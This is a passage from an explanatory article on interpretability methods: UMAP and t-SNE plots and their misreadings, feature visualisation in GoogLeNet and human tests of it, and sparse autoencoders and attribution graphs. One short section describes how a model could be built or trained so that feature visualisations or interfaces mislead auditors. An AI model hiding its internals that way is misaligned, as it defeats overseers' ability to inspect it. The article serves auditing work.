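The first part of the loss pulls similar points together, and the second pushes dissimilar ones apart. The loss is lowest when every ν equals the corresponding μ, so a perfect UMAP plot would reproduce all the graded similarities.

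The software samples links in proportion to their similarity and pulls the two points in each sampled link together. It then pushes one of them away from a few random points, five by default. Calculating the push for every pair would take too long, since 10,000 points form about 50 million pairs.

Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what this shortcut minimises on average. (They had to modify the algorithm slightly to get a proper loss function, but this made no qualitative difference to the plots.) The pull has its intended weight, while the weight of the push falls from 1 − μ to

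w = (total similarity of i + total similarity of j) × random points per link / (2 × number of points)

For 10,000 points with total similarities of about 1.6 each, w is about 0.0008. The plot similarity that minimises the actual loss is μ / (μ + w), which turns the example's similarities of 1, 0.48 and 0.11 into targets of 0.999, 0.998 and 0.993. Linked neighbours get almost the same target whether they are near or much farther away, and unlinked pairs get 0. UMAP therefore preserves little beyond which points are linked.

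Damrich and Hamprecht checked this on data from cells of the worm *C. elegans*. The intended weight of the push averaged 0.9999, but the actual weight never exceeded 0.0043. They then reversed the similarities, so that the most distant of each cell's linked neighbours counted most. This should have ruined the plot if UMAP depended on the graded similarities, but the plot looked much the same, and perhaps slightly better.

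Their simplest test used 1,000 points from a flat ring. The data were already two-dimensional, and the researchers used them as the starting layout, so UMAP could have left every point in place. Instead, it squeezed the ring almost to a line. By the published formula, this result had a higher loss than a layout with all the points infinitely far apart (about 70,000 against 63,000), which is strong evidence that the software was minimising something else.

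The same thing happened to one type of worm cell, which spread out in two directions in a PCA plot but formed a thin strand in the UMAP plot. Such a strand could be a path of development, and a biologist might easily read it as one, but UMAP can also produce strands that aren't in the data.

UMAP has a reputation for showing the overall arrangement of clusters better than t-SNE. Damrich and Hamprecht cite earlier work by Kobak and Linderman that attributes this advantage to UMAP's more informative starting layout. That work found that t-SNE captures more of the overall arrangement when it starts from a similar layout.

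### How people misread the plots

Distill published its warnings in 2016, but the misreadings continue. For *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2025), Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed 136 papers about systems for analysing data with interactive plots, and interviewed 12 researchers who frequently use projections and 8 who study them. They define misuse as using a projection for a task that depends on structure it isn't designed to preserve.

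Jeon and colleagues concluded from earlier benchmarks and user studies that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but unsuitable for judging distances between points or clusters, the density of clusters, or how well labelled classes are separated. The last limitation matters especially in machine learning, where people often colour a plot by class to show how well a classifier tells the classes apart.

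In 44% of the papers, the researchers gave no reason for their choice of projection. Several interviewees regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism". Jeon and colleagues blame users' limited knowledge and think that academic warnings have failed because they rarely motivate people to learn more. They suggest software that helps users choose a suitable method, but worry that fully automatic choices would discourage learning.

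Classifying the papers required some judgement. Where a paper didn't state its task, the reviewers inferred it from the examples. Two people categorised the papers independently, then resolved their differences through discussion. Their initial agreement was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) studied how scientists outside computer science use dimensionality reduction. They counted citations in 21,249 papers and closely read 71 that contained plots: 20 in biology, 20 in chemistry, 17 in business and 14 in physics. The text compared several clusters in 46 of the 71 papers (65%) and gave meaning to regions or axes of the plot in 34 (48%).

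These percentages are not rates of misuse, because PCA was by far the most common method in the sample, and its axes and distances have a definite meaning even if they leave out some of the data. Cashman and colleagues report that misinterpretation was common but do not count it. Their examples include papers that treated distances between clusters as real under methods that do not preserve them, drew labelled axes on t-SNE and UMAP plots, or ran statistical tests on coordinates distorted by a projection. Many papers also left out settings such as perplexity, so readers could not tell whether the researchers had tried several and published the most convenient.

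The two studies are good evidence that the problem is widespread, but they don't establish how widespread it is. They also aren't fully independent, since Hyeon Jeon worked on both.

### The dispute over single-cell plots

The most heated argument is in single-cell biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, says that most papers in the field include a UMAP or t-SNE plot. It calls the distances between cell types in a UMAP plot meaningless and says the plot mainly gives a glimpse of how many cell types there are. The mouse-brain cell type that UMAP split into two distant clusters suggests that even this number needs checking.

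Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, accepts that UMAP is a powerful tool for exploring data but warns that people who don't understand how it works can easily misinterpret the results. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* reports that other critics have compared the plots to art or to reading tea leaves and want scientists to give them up entirely.

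That review defends the plots. Its contributors include Leland McInnes, one of UMAP's creators, and Damrich and Hamprecht, who evidently did not reject the method after their finding about the loss function. They concede that distortion is inevitable and argue that the plots are for exploration, where the aim is to notice unexpected patterns and then test them by other means. They say that in their own work such plots revealed a common precursor of two cell types and clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. Plots can also expose duplicated samples and wrong labels.

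The review also argues that a published plot lets readers examine the structure of the data for themselves, since few would ever download the data to do so. It adds that clustering algorithms attract less criticism than such plots, although they typically force every item into a single group, which arguably distorts the data more.

I find the case for exploration convincing, since a false lead costs little if someone tests it before relying on it.

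But scientists often skip the test. In the papers that Cashman and colleagues read, researchers most often used plots for confirmation, taking the visible separation of known groups as evidence that their measurements could distinguish them. One physics paper used separation in a PCA plot to support the claim that an "electronic tongue" could identify the floral origin of honey. The defence of exploratory plots doesn't cover this use. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on all the dimensions instead, which would test the claim directly.

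### Measuring the errors

A projection can put points next to each other that were far apart in the original space, and it can separate points that were close. Trustworthiness measures the first kind of error, and continuity measures the second.

To calculate trustworthiness, take each point's k nearest neighbours in the plot and find the intruders, which are not among its k nearest in the original space. Each intruder's penalty is its rank in the original space minus k. With n points in total, and k less than half of n,

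trustworthiness = 1 − 2 × (sum of penalties) / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))

A score of 1 means there are no intruders. Continuity uses the same formula with the two spaces swapped, so it penalises original neighbours that are no longer neighbours in the plot.

Suppose a plot has ten points, k = 2, and only one point has a wrong neighbour. One of that point's two nearest neighbours in the plot was its seventh nearest in the original data, so the penalty is 7 − 2 = 5 and trustworthiness is 1 − 10/260, or 0.96. The original neighbour it displaced is third nearest in the plot, so the penalty is 3 − 2 = 1 and continuity is 1 − 2/260, or 0.99.

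Both scores depend on ranks within small neighbourhoods. Moving whole clusters around the plot could leave both scores almost unchanged, provided that each point kept its near neighbours. High scores therefore support conclusions about neighbours but not about the distances between clusters. The correlation between the original and plotted distances is more relevant for those. All three measures are averages over the whole plot, so a good result can hide a badly distorted region.

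### Tools that show where a plot is distorted

Some tools display the errors point by point. An early example is *t-viSNE* (2020), an interactive system for assessing t-SNE plots that lets users examine distortion and the formation of groups together. t-SNE and UMAP give positions only to the points in the data set. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) extends the map to every possible input, so that users can study where it is discontinuous.

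*FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure local stretching and shrinking in any projection that is reasonably smooth over small regions. For each point, the method takes the nearest neighbours in the original space and fits a linear rule that predicts their displacements in the plot from their original displacements. It then calculates the largest factor by which this rule stretches any direction. If a neighbour 0.1 away in that direction lands 0.3 away in the plot, the factor is 3. The tool colours each point by this factor, with values above 1 indicating stretching and values below 1 indicating shrinking. Because the units of a t-SNE plot are arbitrary, differences between regions are more informative than the values themselves.

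Meneses and colleagues compared these values with a simpler measure, the average distance to a point's neighbours in the plot divided by the average in the original space. For t-SNE, the correlation was at least 0.86 on four data sets with 13 to 34 dimensions, but only 0.37 to 0.63 on three with more than 100. This is a concern when inspecting models because their representations usually have hundreds of dimensions.

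FADEx also estimates which of the original dimensions most affect a point's position. The researchers adapted an image classifier to 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, took a 512-dimensional representation of each photograph, and plotted them with t-SNE. Most of the cats and dogs formed two large groups, but a few small clusters contained both animals. FADEx traced these clusters to wire fences and grids that filled much of the photographs. It also linked one cat's position among the dogs to the part of the image showing its legs.

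This helps a developer who might otherwise have invented a story about unusual breeds. It explains where t-SNE put the photographs and suggests that the classifier's representation encodes fences. Whether the classifier uses fences to tell cats from dogs is a separate question, and Meneses and colleagues say that the apparent match between the two needs further investigation.

Tools like these may also have trouble reaching the people who need them. None of the 71 papers that Cashman and colleagues surveyed used the kind of interactive analysis that visualisation researchers develop.

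### What a reader can safely conclude

The safest conclusions from a t-SNE or UMAP plot concern close neighbours, and most others need a check in the original space.

| Conclusion from the plot | Reliability | Check in the original space |
|---|---|---|
| Two adjacent points are similar | Usually good if trustworthiness is high | Look at their neighbour lists |
| Some points form a group | A reasonable hypothesis | Compare distances within the group with distances to the nearest outsiders |
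| A wide gap means a large difference | Poor | Make the same comparison |
| Group A is more like B than C | Poor | Compare the average distances between the groups |
| Group A is more varied than B | Poor | Compare the average distances within each group |
| A point inside a group is typical of it | Uncertain | Compare its distance to its nearest neighbours with what is normal for the group |

The last row needs some explanation, because Jeon and colleagues list finding outliers among the tasks that suit these methods. That is reasonable for a point whose label differs from those around it, like the cat among the dogs. But t-SNE chooses each point's width to give it some close neighbours, however isolated it is, so a very unusual point may end up beside an ordinary group. A plot without visible outliers is therefore weak evidence that the data have none.

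Two points can never be farther apart in a PCA plot than in the original space. Points that are far apart in the plot are therefore far apart in the data too, which t-SNE and UMAP plots do not guarantee. Points that look close in a PCA plot may still be far apart in the original space.

Suppose the lender's auditor makes a t-SNE plot of the larger model's representations and finds a cluster of refused applicants far from everyone else. She can use it to decide whose files to read first. Before reporting that the model places these people in a distinct group, she should measure the distances in all 300 dimensions. If members of the cluster are on average 4.1 units from each other and 4.3 from the nearest applicants outside it, the separation is slight, even if the gap looks wide on the plot.

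## Images that show what parts of a vision model respond to

A plot of a model's representations can show which inputs the model treats alike, but not what any one unit responds to. For vision models, researchers can try to show this with feature visualisation, which computes an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. Someone then looks at the image and works out, or guesses, what the unit detects.

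Most of the work described here dates from 2015 to 2023, and much of it is about one network, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which won a contest for classifying photographs in 2014. GoogLeNet assigns each image to one of 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It runs the same small detectors at every position in the image. All the copies of one detector form a channel, which researchers often treat as one unit.

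### Climbing towards a stronger activation

Feature visualisation adjusts an image while keeping fixed the weights that the network learned in training. The software usually starts from random noise and calculates the gradient, a list of how a small change to each pixel would affect the chosen activation. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the process, often thousands of times. This method is called gradient ascent.

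Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009. The early images were hard to recognise, so *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added several regularisers, which are ways of pushing the image towards something more natural. In its simplest form, the software looks for the image x that maximises

a(x) − λ × R(x)

where a(x) is the activation, R(x) is a penalty that is large for unnatural images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Each step is

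new x = x + step size × (gradient of a − λ × gradient of R)

Take an invented unit that responds to a row of four pixels, with values from −1 (black) to 1 (white):

a(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄

At plain grey, (0, 0, 0, 0), the gradient is (2, −1, 2, −1). A step of size 0.1 gives (0.2, −0.1, 0.2, −0.1) and raises the activation from 0 to 1. Without a penalty, the process ends at (1, −1, 1, −1), a row of sharp stripes with an activation of 6.

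Now let the penalty be the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and set λ to 0.5. The stripes have a penalty of 12, so their total falls to 6 − 6 = 0. The best image is now (1, 0.5, 1, 0), with an activation of 3.5, a penalty of 1.5 and a total of 2.75. It looks smoother but is a worse guide to the unit. The second pixel is light grey even though brightness there lowers the activation, and a viewer would not guess that the unit responds most to sharp black and white stripes.

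### What each regulariser adds to the picture

Real networks need regularisers much more than this toy does. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain in the Distill article *Feature Visualization* that maximising an activation in GoogLeNet without a regulariser produces an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns that don't occur in photographs. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. The patterns arise partly because some layers skip positions or pool neighbouring values, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

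| Method | What it does | Bias it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalty | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step | Suppresses real edges along with the noise |
| Random transformations | Shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step | Favours patterns that survive these changes |
| Learned prior | Uses a second model, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic | Some of the content may come from the second model |
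| Real photographs only | Searches a data set for the images that activate the unit most | Shows whatever tends to accompany the feature |

Some bias from random transformations seems unavoidable, though *Feature Visualization* does not discuss it. If a unit responds only to a line at one exact angle, rotating the image by a few degrees at every step will tend to blur or weaken that line. For most of its pictures, the paper used 2,560 steps, each of which shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

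The team also had the software adjust the coarse and fine wave patterns that make up an image instead of its pixels. The resulting pictures were very different and apparently better. The researchers couldn't tell whether the change only sped up the search or also steered it towards certain results.

The main argument for computing images is that they can separate features that occur together in photographs. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so a person looking at photographs can't easily tell which of the two activates a unit. A computed image should contain only what raises the activation. But if the regulariser is strong, some of the image comes from the regulariser instead, and if it is weak, the image may have little to do with how the unit behaves on photographs.

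To picture a whole class, such as "goldfish", the software can maximise either the class's score or its probability. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximising the score gives better images. One possible reason is that the probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. If two classes each have a score of 2, the probability of each is 50%. Lowering one score to −1 raises the probability of the other class to 95%, although the image contains no more evidence for it.

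### From single pictures to a map of the network

The same article shows how generating several images can correct an interpretation based on one. For one GoogLeNet unit, the software produced an image with two eyes and downward-curving edges, which looked like the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several images together, with a penalty for similarity. For each image, they recorded how strongly every pair of channels was active in the same places, and the penalty was the cosine similarity between these records. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges curving upwards, so the better hypothesis was that the unit responded to fur.

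Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit. But forcing the images to differ from one another can also introduce unrelated objects, such as eyes, so a varied set of images needs checking too.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) used these pictures to describe how the network processes one photograph. Its "semantic dictionary" lists the units active at a given position, strongest first, and shows each unit's picture instead of its number. For a photograph of a Labrador, the list includes pictures that resemble floppy ears, snouts and fur. The article then adds attributions, which estimate how much each unit contributed to the output "Labrador retriever". It uses pictures rather than verbal labels because GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that differ in the length and droop of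 the ears, and a single label would hide those differences.

Its authors chose GoogLeNet because its units seemed unusually meaningful, and they did not know why. The examples are therefore a favourable case.

A list of units for one photograph gives no overview of the network. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, tried to provide one. They built each atlas in four steps:

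1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through the network and record the activations of one layer at one random position in each.
2. Place the resulting vectors on a plane with UMAP or t-SNE.
3. Divide the plane into a grid and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Compute an image for each average and display it in that cell.

Across a map of a middle layer of GoogLeNet, the images change from animal heads to fur, then legs, then ground, then water. Each cell shows a combination of activations typical of real photographs, rather than the response of a single unit.

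The atlas has all the problems of the UMAP or t-SNE plot beneath it. Averaging adds another, because the plot may put quite different vectors in the same cell, and their average may resemble none of them. The researchers also tried grouping the vectors with ordinary clustering methods, but judged the resulting images less interpretable. That is a reasonable way to choose an interface, but not to determine which images are more faithful.

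### The baseball and the shark

The atlas did lead to a testable prediction. Carter and colleagues compared the activations that supported "grey whale" with those that supported "great white shark". One image on the shark side looked partly like a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and partly like the red stitching on a baseball. The network also associated this image with balls, especially baseballs. If one detector responded to both features, a baseball in a picture might make the network more likely to classify it as a great white shark.

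The researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top prediction changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the baseball, the top prediction became "baseball".

They then tried ten patches, covering this and similar pairs of classes, on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the model's answer to the class the researchers had predicted in about two in five photographs, and in about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also tested patches of random noise for comparison, because any patch might change the answer by hiding part of the whale.

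This is good evidence that the atlas revealed something real about GoogLeNet, since the prediction was specific and rather surprising. It is weaker evidence for the explanation, because the researchers changed the photograph and not the detector, so the baseball could have raised the shark score through some other part of the network. A more direct test would set the detector's activation to zero while the network processed the whale with the baseball. If the network still classified the image as "great white shark", the detector would not have been necessary for the mistake.

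The researchers also note that many comparisons between classes reveal no such patch, and that they tested only one model. Software that directly searches for misleading patches finds far more effective ones than the baseball, which a person chose based on their understanding of the model.

### Units with several meanings

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) extended the study of what units respond to by examining how the network produces those responses. They proposed that features are the basic elements of neural networks, that the weights between features form understandable "circuits", and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. They called all three claims speculative and described their evidence for the last one as anecdotal.

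In one circuit, a unit in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows at the top of a region and wheels at the bottom, and its weights show how it combines them. The next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a separate car unit. This is an example of superposition in a real network, and it works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

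Some units respond to unrelated things. One GoogLeNet unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rule out the possibility that it detects a subtle property shared by cats and cars, because the images computed for it contain distinct whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, lists studies from 2016 and 2020 that also found vision units responding to unrelated concepts.

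A single picture of a unit that responds to two different things is misleading because gradient ascent ends at one peak. Suppose a unit's activation is the larger of 10 × c and 8 × v, where c and v measure from 0 to 1 how much an image resembles a cat's face and the front of a car. A perfect cat's face gives the highest activation, 10. But if gradient ascent starts from random noise with c = 0.02 and v = 0.03, the car term is larger (0.24 against 0.20). Small steps then raise only v, and the process ends with a car and an activation of 8. Either picture leaves out half of what the unit responds to. Someone who saw only the cat would not expect a photograph of a car to produce 80% of the maximum activation.

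Penalising similarity between pictures helps here, and *Feature Visualization* used this method to find cats, foxes and cars in this unit's responses. But it doesn't make circuits easy to read, because if one unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships.

Individual units may be the wrong things to picture. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions in a layer seemed as meaningful as individual units. David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues later found that units were interpretable more often than random directions. *Feature Visualization* agrees but adds that random directions often look interpretable too, which is a reason to be cautious about any picture that seems to make sense. Sparse autoencoders are a later attempt to find better directions systematically.

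### Testing the pictures on people

All the Distill articles relied mainly on their authors' own judgement of what the pictures showed. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the pictures help other people predict what a unit will do.

Each participant saw nine images that activated a GoogLeNet unit strongly and nine that activated it least. Between these sets were two new photographs, and the participant had to choose the one that activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. In some trials the reference images were feature visualisations made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, and in others they were ordinary photographs, which the researchers had meant as a simple baseline.

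In the first experiment, ten people were 82% accurate with the computed images (± 4 points, two standard errors) and 92% accurate with the photographs (± 2). They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. In the second experiment, with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with computed images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, as readers of articles often do, accuracy fell to 64% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people, and accuracy was only slightly higher for units that researchers had picked for their clarity than for random ones.

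Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a model behaves on natural images, which is true of most practical uses. But people can do the task without understanding what causes a unit to respond. A person who sees nine photographs of dogs can choose the new photograph of a dog without knowing whether the unit responds to the dog's eyes, its fur or the grass behind it, which is what computed images are meant to help show.

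In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could predict how hiding part of an image would affect a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and the other left it as high as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. For example, someone who knew that the unit responded to a dog's eyes should choose the copy with visible eyes.

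The test had five groups of 50 online participants, each with different reference images:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine feature visualisations | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and visualisations (three groups) | 66–67% |

Feature visualisations helped, but by only about one extra correct answer in 14, and they were no better than photographs. Simple rules did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible was right 63% of the time, without any reference images. Two of the researchers who designed the experiment took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points above the online participants, so inattention probably doesn't explain the result.

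The test may understate what people understood. The patches all had the same size and shape, so they could not always cover exactly the part that mattered, and in some photographs the two patches had similar effects. Accuracy tended to be higher when the effects differed more. Accuracy also varied widely between units. People did well on one that apparently responded to yellow and black, but were close to chance on many others. Still, all the groups faced these difficulties, and the supposed advantage of computed images did not appear.

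### Whether larger models have clearer units

Larger models might be easier to interpret because they have more units, so fewer features need to share each one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the earlier task of choosing between two photographs. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people on 767 units in nine models. The models ranged in size from 6.8 million weights (GoogLeNet) to 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million.

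Neither kind of scale helped. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every model, and slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. They also did better with photographs than with feature visualisations on every model where the researchers compared the two. Training a model to resist adversarial examples made its feature visualisations considerably more useful, but still much less useful than photographs.

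Even the 80% figure overstates performance, because the test photographs came from the two extremes of each unit's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues report that performance dropped dramatically with less extreme photographs. Most activations in a working model are not extreme, so this is a serious limitation for explaining ordinary outputs.

The study is weaker evidence about today's vision models, many of which have far more than 89 million weights. It also tested individual units, so a model with clear features along other directions could have scored badly. Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel worked on all three of these human studies, so replication by another group would be valuable. But the results are consistent, so the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that a picture of a unit explains it.

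### When a picture does not reflect ordinary behaviour

People might misread an accurate picture of what a unit does. More fundamentally, the picture may not reflect how the unit processes photographs. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2023 that feature visualisations are not guaranteed to be reliable and might mislead, as Zimmermann and colleagues noted the same year.

Suppose a unit receives signals by two routes. The first responds to dogs' faces and can raise the activation to 10. The second is inactive for every real photograph, but in images with the kind of smooth, repetitive texture that gradient ascent produces, it responds to flowers and can raise the activation to 50. Gradient ascent will therefore produce a picture of flowers, because flowers give the higher activation. The picture does activate the unit very strongly, but it would be wrong to conclude that the unit detects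 flowers in photographs.

Such a route could arise by accident, since training on photographs does little to control how a network responds to other images. Someone could also add one on purpose to hide what a unit does. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raised a related concern in 2018, that training a model until its internals look right in an interface might produce a model that misleads the interface's users. An auditor who receives only a set of pictures from a company has no protection against either problem.

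### Using many examples and changing the model

The simplest remedy is to look at many real examples, including photographs that activate the unit only moderately. These would reveal that the cat unit also responds to cars and the flower unit to dogs. Borowski and colleagues also found that people predicted a unit's response better with nine examples than with one, and better still when they also saw the images that activated it least.

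Combining photographs with computed images is sensible because a disagreement between them is a warning. The combination doesn't seem to improve people's predictions by itself, since the group that saw a mixture in the 2021 experiment did no better than the others.

Olah and colleagues went much further with a family of GoogLeNet units that seem to detect curves at different angles. The images they computed to activate these units contained curves, and so did the photographs that activated them strongly. When they tested the units on artificial curves, each responded only to those near its expected angle. Straight lines and sharp corners did not activate the units strongly. When they rotated a photograph, one unit's activation faded as the next unit's rose. The units' input weights showed how the network assembled long curves from shorter ones, and their outputs went to detectors for circles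 and spirals. The researchers also set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following their account of how the originals worked, and it behaved much like them.

The first four tests concern only what activates the units, while the later ones examine how the network computes and uses them, which a picture cannot show. The hand-built detector is especially convincing because it would probably not have worked if the account of the weights had been wrong. Olah and colleagues add that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Shi and colleagues set much the same standard for faithfulness in their scale of claims.

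Even these tests could not rule out a rare second trigger. They are also slow. Olah and colleagues describe spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and say they had only begun to understand a single vision model.

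## Features and attribution graphs in language models

Studying neurons one at a time, as Olah and colleagues did with GoogLeNet, is impractical for a large language model because there are far more neurons and most of them respond to several unrelated things, probably due to superposition. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders instead to find the directions in activation space that represent individual features.

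### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns a large dictionary of features, each with its own direction, and rewrites every activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard version, which has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

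strengths = max(0, encoder weights · x + encoder bias)

reconstruction = decoder weights · strengths + decoder bias

loss = squared distance between x and its reconstruction + λ × (sum of the strengths)

Here x is the activation vector. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the average loss over a large body of text. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most strengths to zero.

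In a simple example, a layer with only two units stores three features, for French text, legal text and computer code, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three directions, all the biases are zero, and λ is 0.1.

A French novel gives the activation vector (2, 0). The encoder's dot products are 2, −1 and −1, so the strengths are 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which matches the original vector exactly, and the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

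Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would also give an exact reconstruction, because the three directions add up to zero, but they would describe the novel as partly legal text and partly code. The sparsity penalty prevents this by raising the loss to 0.5.

The penalty also tends to make the strengths too small, because training favours changes that lower the loss, and reducing the French strength from 2 to 1.95 lowers it very slightly, to 0.1975. Some newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features directly. TopK, for example, keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token (a word or part of a word).

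In a French contract, the French and legal features both have strength 1, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the encoder returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The encoder identifies the right features but halves their strengths because their directions partly cancel. The method therefore works best when few features are present at once, or when their directions are nearly at right angles to each other.

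Real dictionaries are much larger. Korznikov and colleagues studied a layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, that represents each token with 2,304 numbers. Each of their dictionaries had 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 active on a typical token. Training each one on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

### A feature page, part by part

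The features that training produces are directions without names, so someone has to work out what each one responds to. Neuronpedia is a public website where people can look up the features of open models, whose weights anyone can download. It labels one feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B "documentation links and related topics".

A feature page usually lists the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Language models have no simple equivalent of the images that researchers compute for vision models, because software can't change a word slightly the way it can change a pixel. Neuronpedia instead runs the model on a fixed collection of texts and records the activations. For one set of Gemma pages, it used 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens.

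The documentation feature is active on 0.006% of tokens, which would be about 7,300 tokens in a collection of that size. A reader would see only the strongest of these examples. Weaker activations are often harder to interpret, as Zimmermann and colleagues found with photographs.

The page also lists the feature's output effects, the tokens whose scores it directly raises or lowers. The documentation feature raises "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", and lowers "official" and "documentation". The software computes these lists by multiplying the feature's direction by the weights that turn the model's final vector into a score for each token. This calculation leaves out any effect the feature has through later layers, so the lists are usually more informative for features near the end of the model.

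These lists suggest that the feature's role is more specific than its label. It may help the model produce the section headings of a software manual, perhaps after the word "documentation" has appeared. A reader could test this hypothesis by typing in some text and checking where the feature activates.

Another language model writes most of Neuronpedia's feature labels. In one method, it receives the 24 tokens around each peak in a feature's activation and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. The labels vary in quality. One Gemma feature has the label "dashboard development. managed dashboard projects", but the tokens it promotes include "Resolved" and the fragment "VIDED". Another has the labelling model's working notes in place of a label, including a reminder to write a concise explanation. Users can vote on labels and add their own.

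Finally, users can steer the model, which means adding a feature's direction to its activations while it writes:

new x = x + steering strength × feature direction

If turning up a "cat" feature makes the model write about cats, the feature's direction affects the output. But the steering strength may be far higher than any value the feature reaches on ordinary text, so the model may not normally use the feature that way.

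Steering one feature can unintentionally change others. In the two-unit example, adding the legal direction at strength 2 to the French novel's vector gives (1, 1.73). The encoder then returns 1 for French, half its earlier value, and 1 for legal text.

| Part of the page | What it measures | What remains interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating texts | The feature's activation on each token of one collection | What the texts have in common |
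| Output effects | The feature's direct effect on each token's score | What the feature does in the model |
| Label | Nothing | All of it |
| Steering | The text the model writes at a chosen strength | Whether the feature has the same role in ordinary use |

### From features to an attribution graph

A feature page describes one feature across many texts, while an attribution graph shows how features influence one another and the model's output on a single prompt. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two papers on these graphs in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

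The method starts with a replacement model. For this, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, which uses a few features to predict the outputs of a model's MLPs from their inputs. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. A sparse autoencoder would not have been enough, because it reproduces the vector it receives and so doesn't show how the features in one layer produce those in the next.

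An 18-layer test model with every MLP replaced by its transcoder predicted the same next token as the original model 50% of the time. The test used tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

The replacement model is not accurate enough to explain individual outputs, so the researchers adjust it for each prompt. They copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from earlier ones, and hold them fixed. They also add error terms to correct for the difference between the transcoder's output and the original MLP's. The adjusted model then matches the original exactly on that prompt. The adjustments guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

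The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible output tokens. Each edge has a number:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If the attention patterns and some rescaling factors are held fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, a feature might receive 2.0 from one feature (activation 4, weight 0.5), 1.2 from a second, 0.4 from a third and 0.4 from an error node. Half of its total input of 4.0 comes from the first feature, and the 0.4 from the error node is unexplained.

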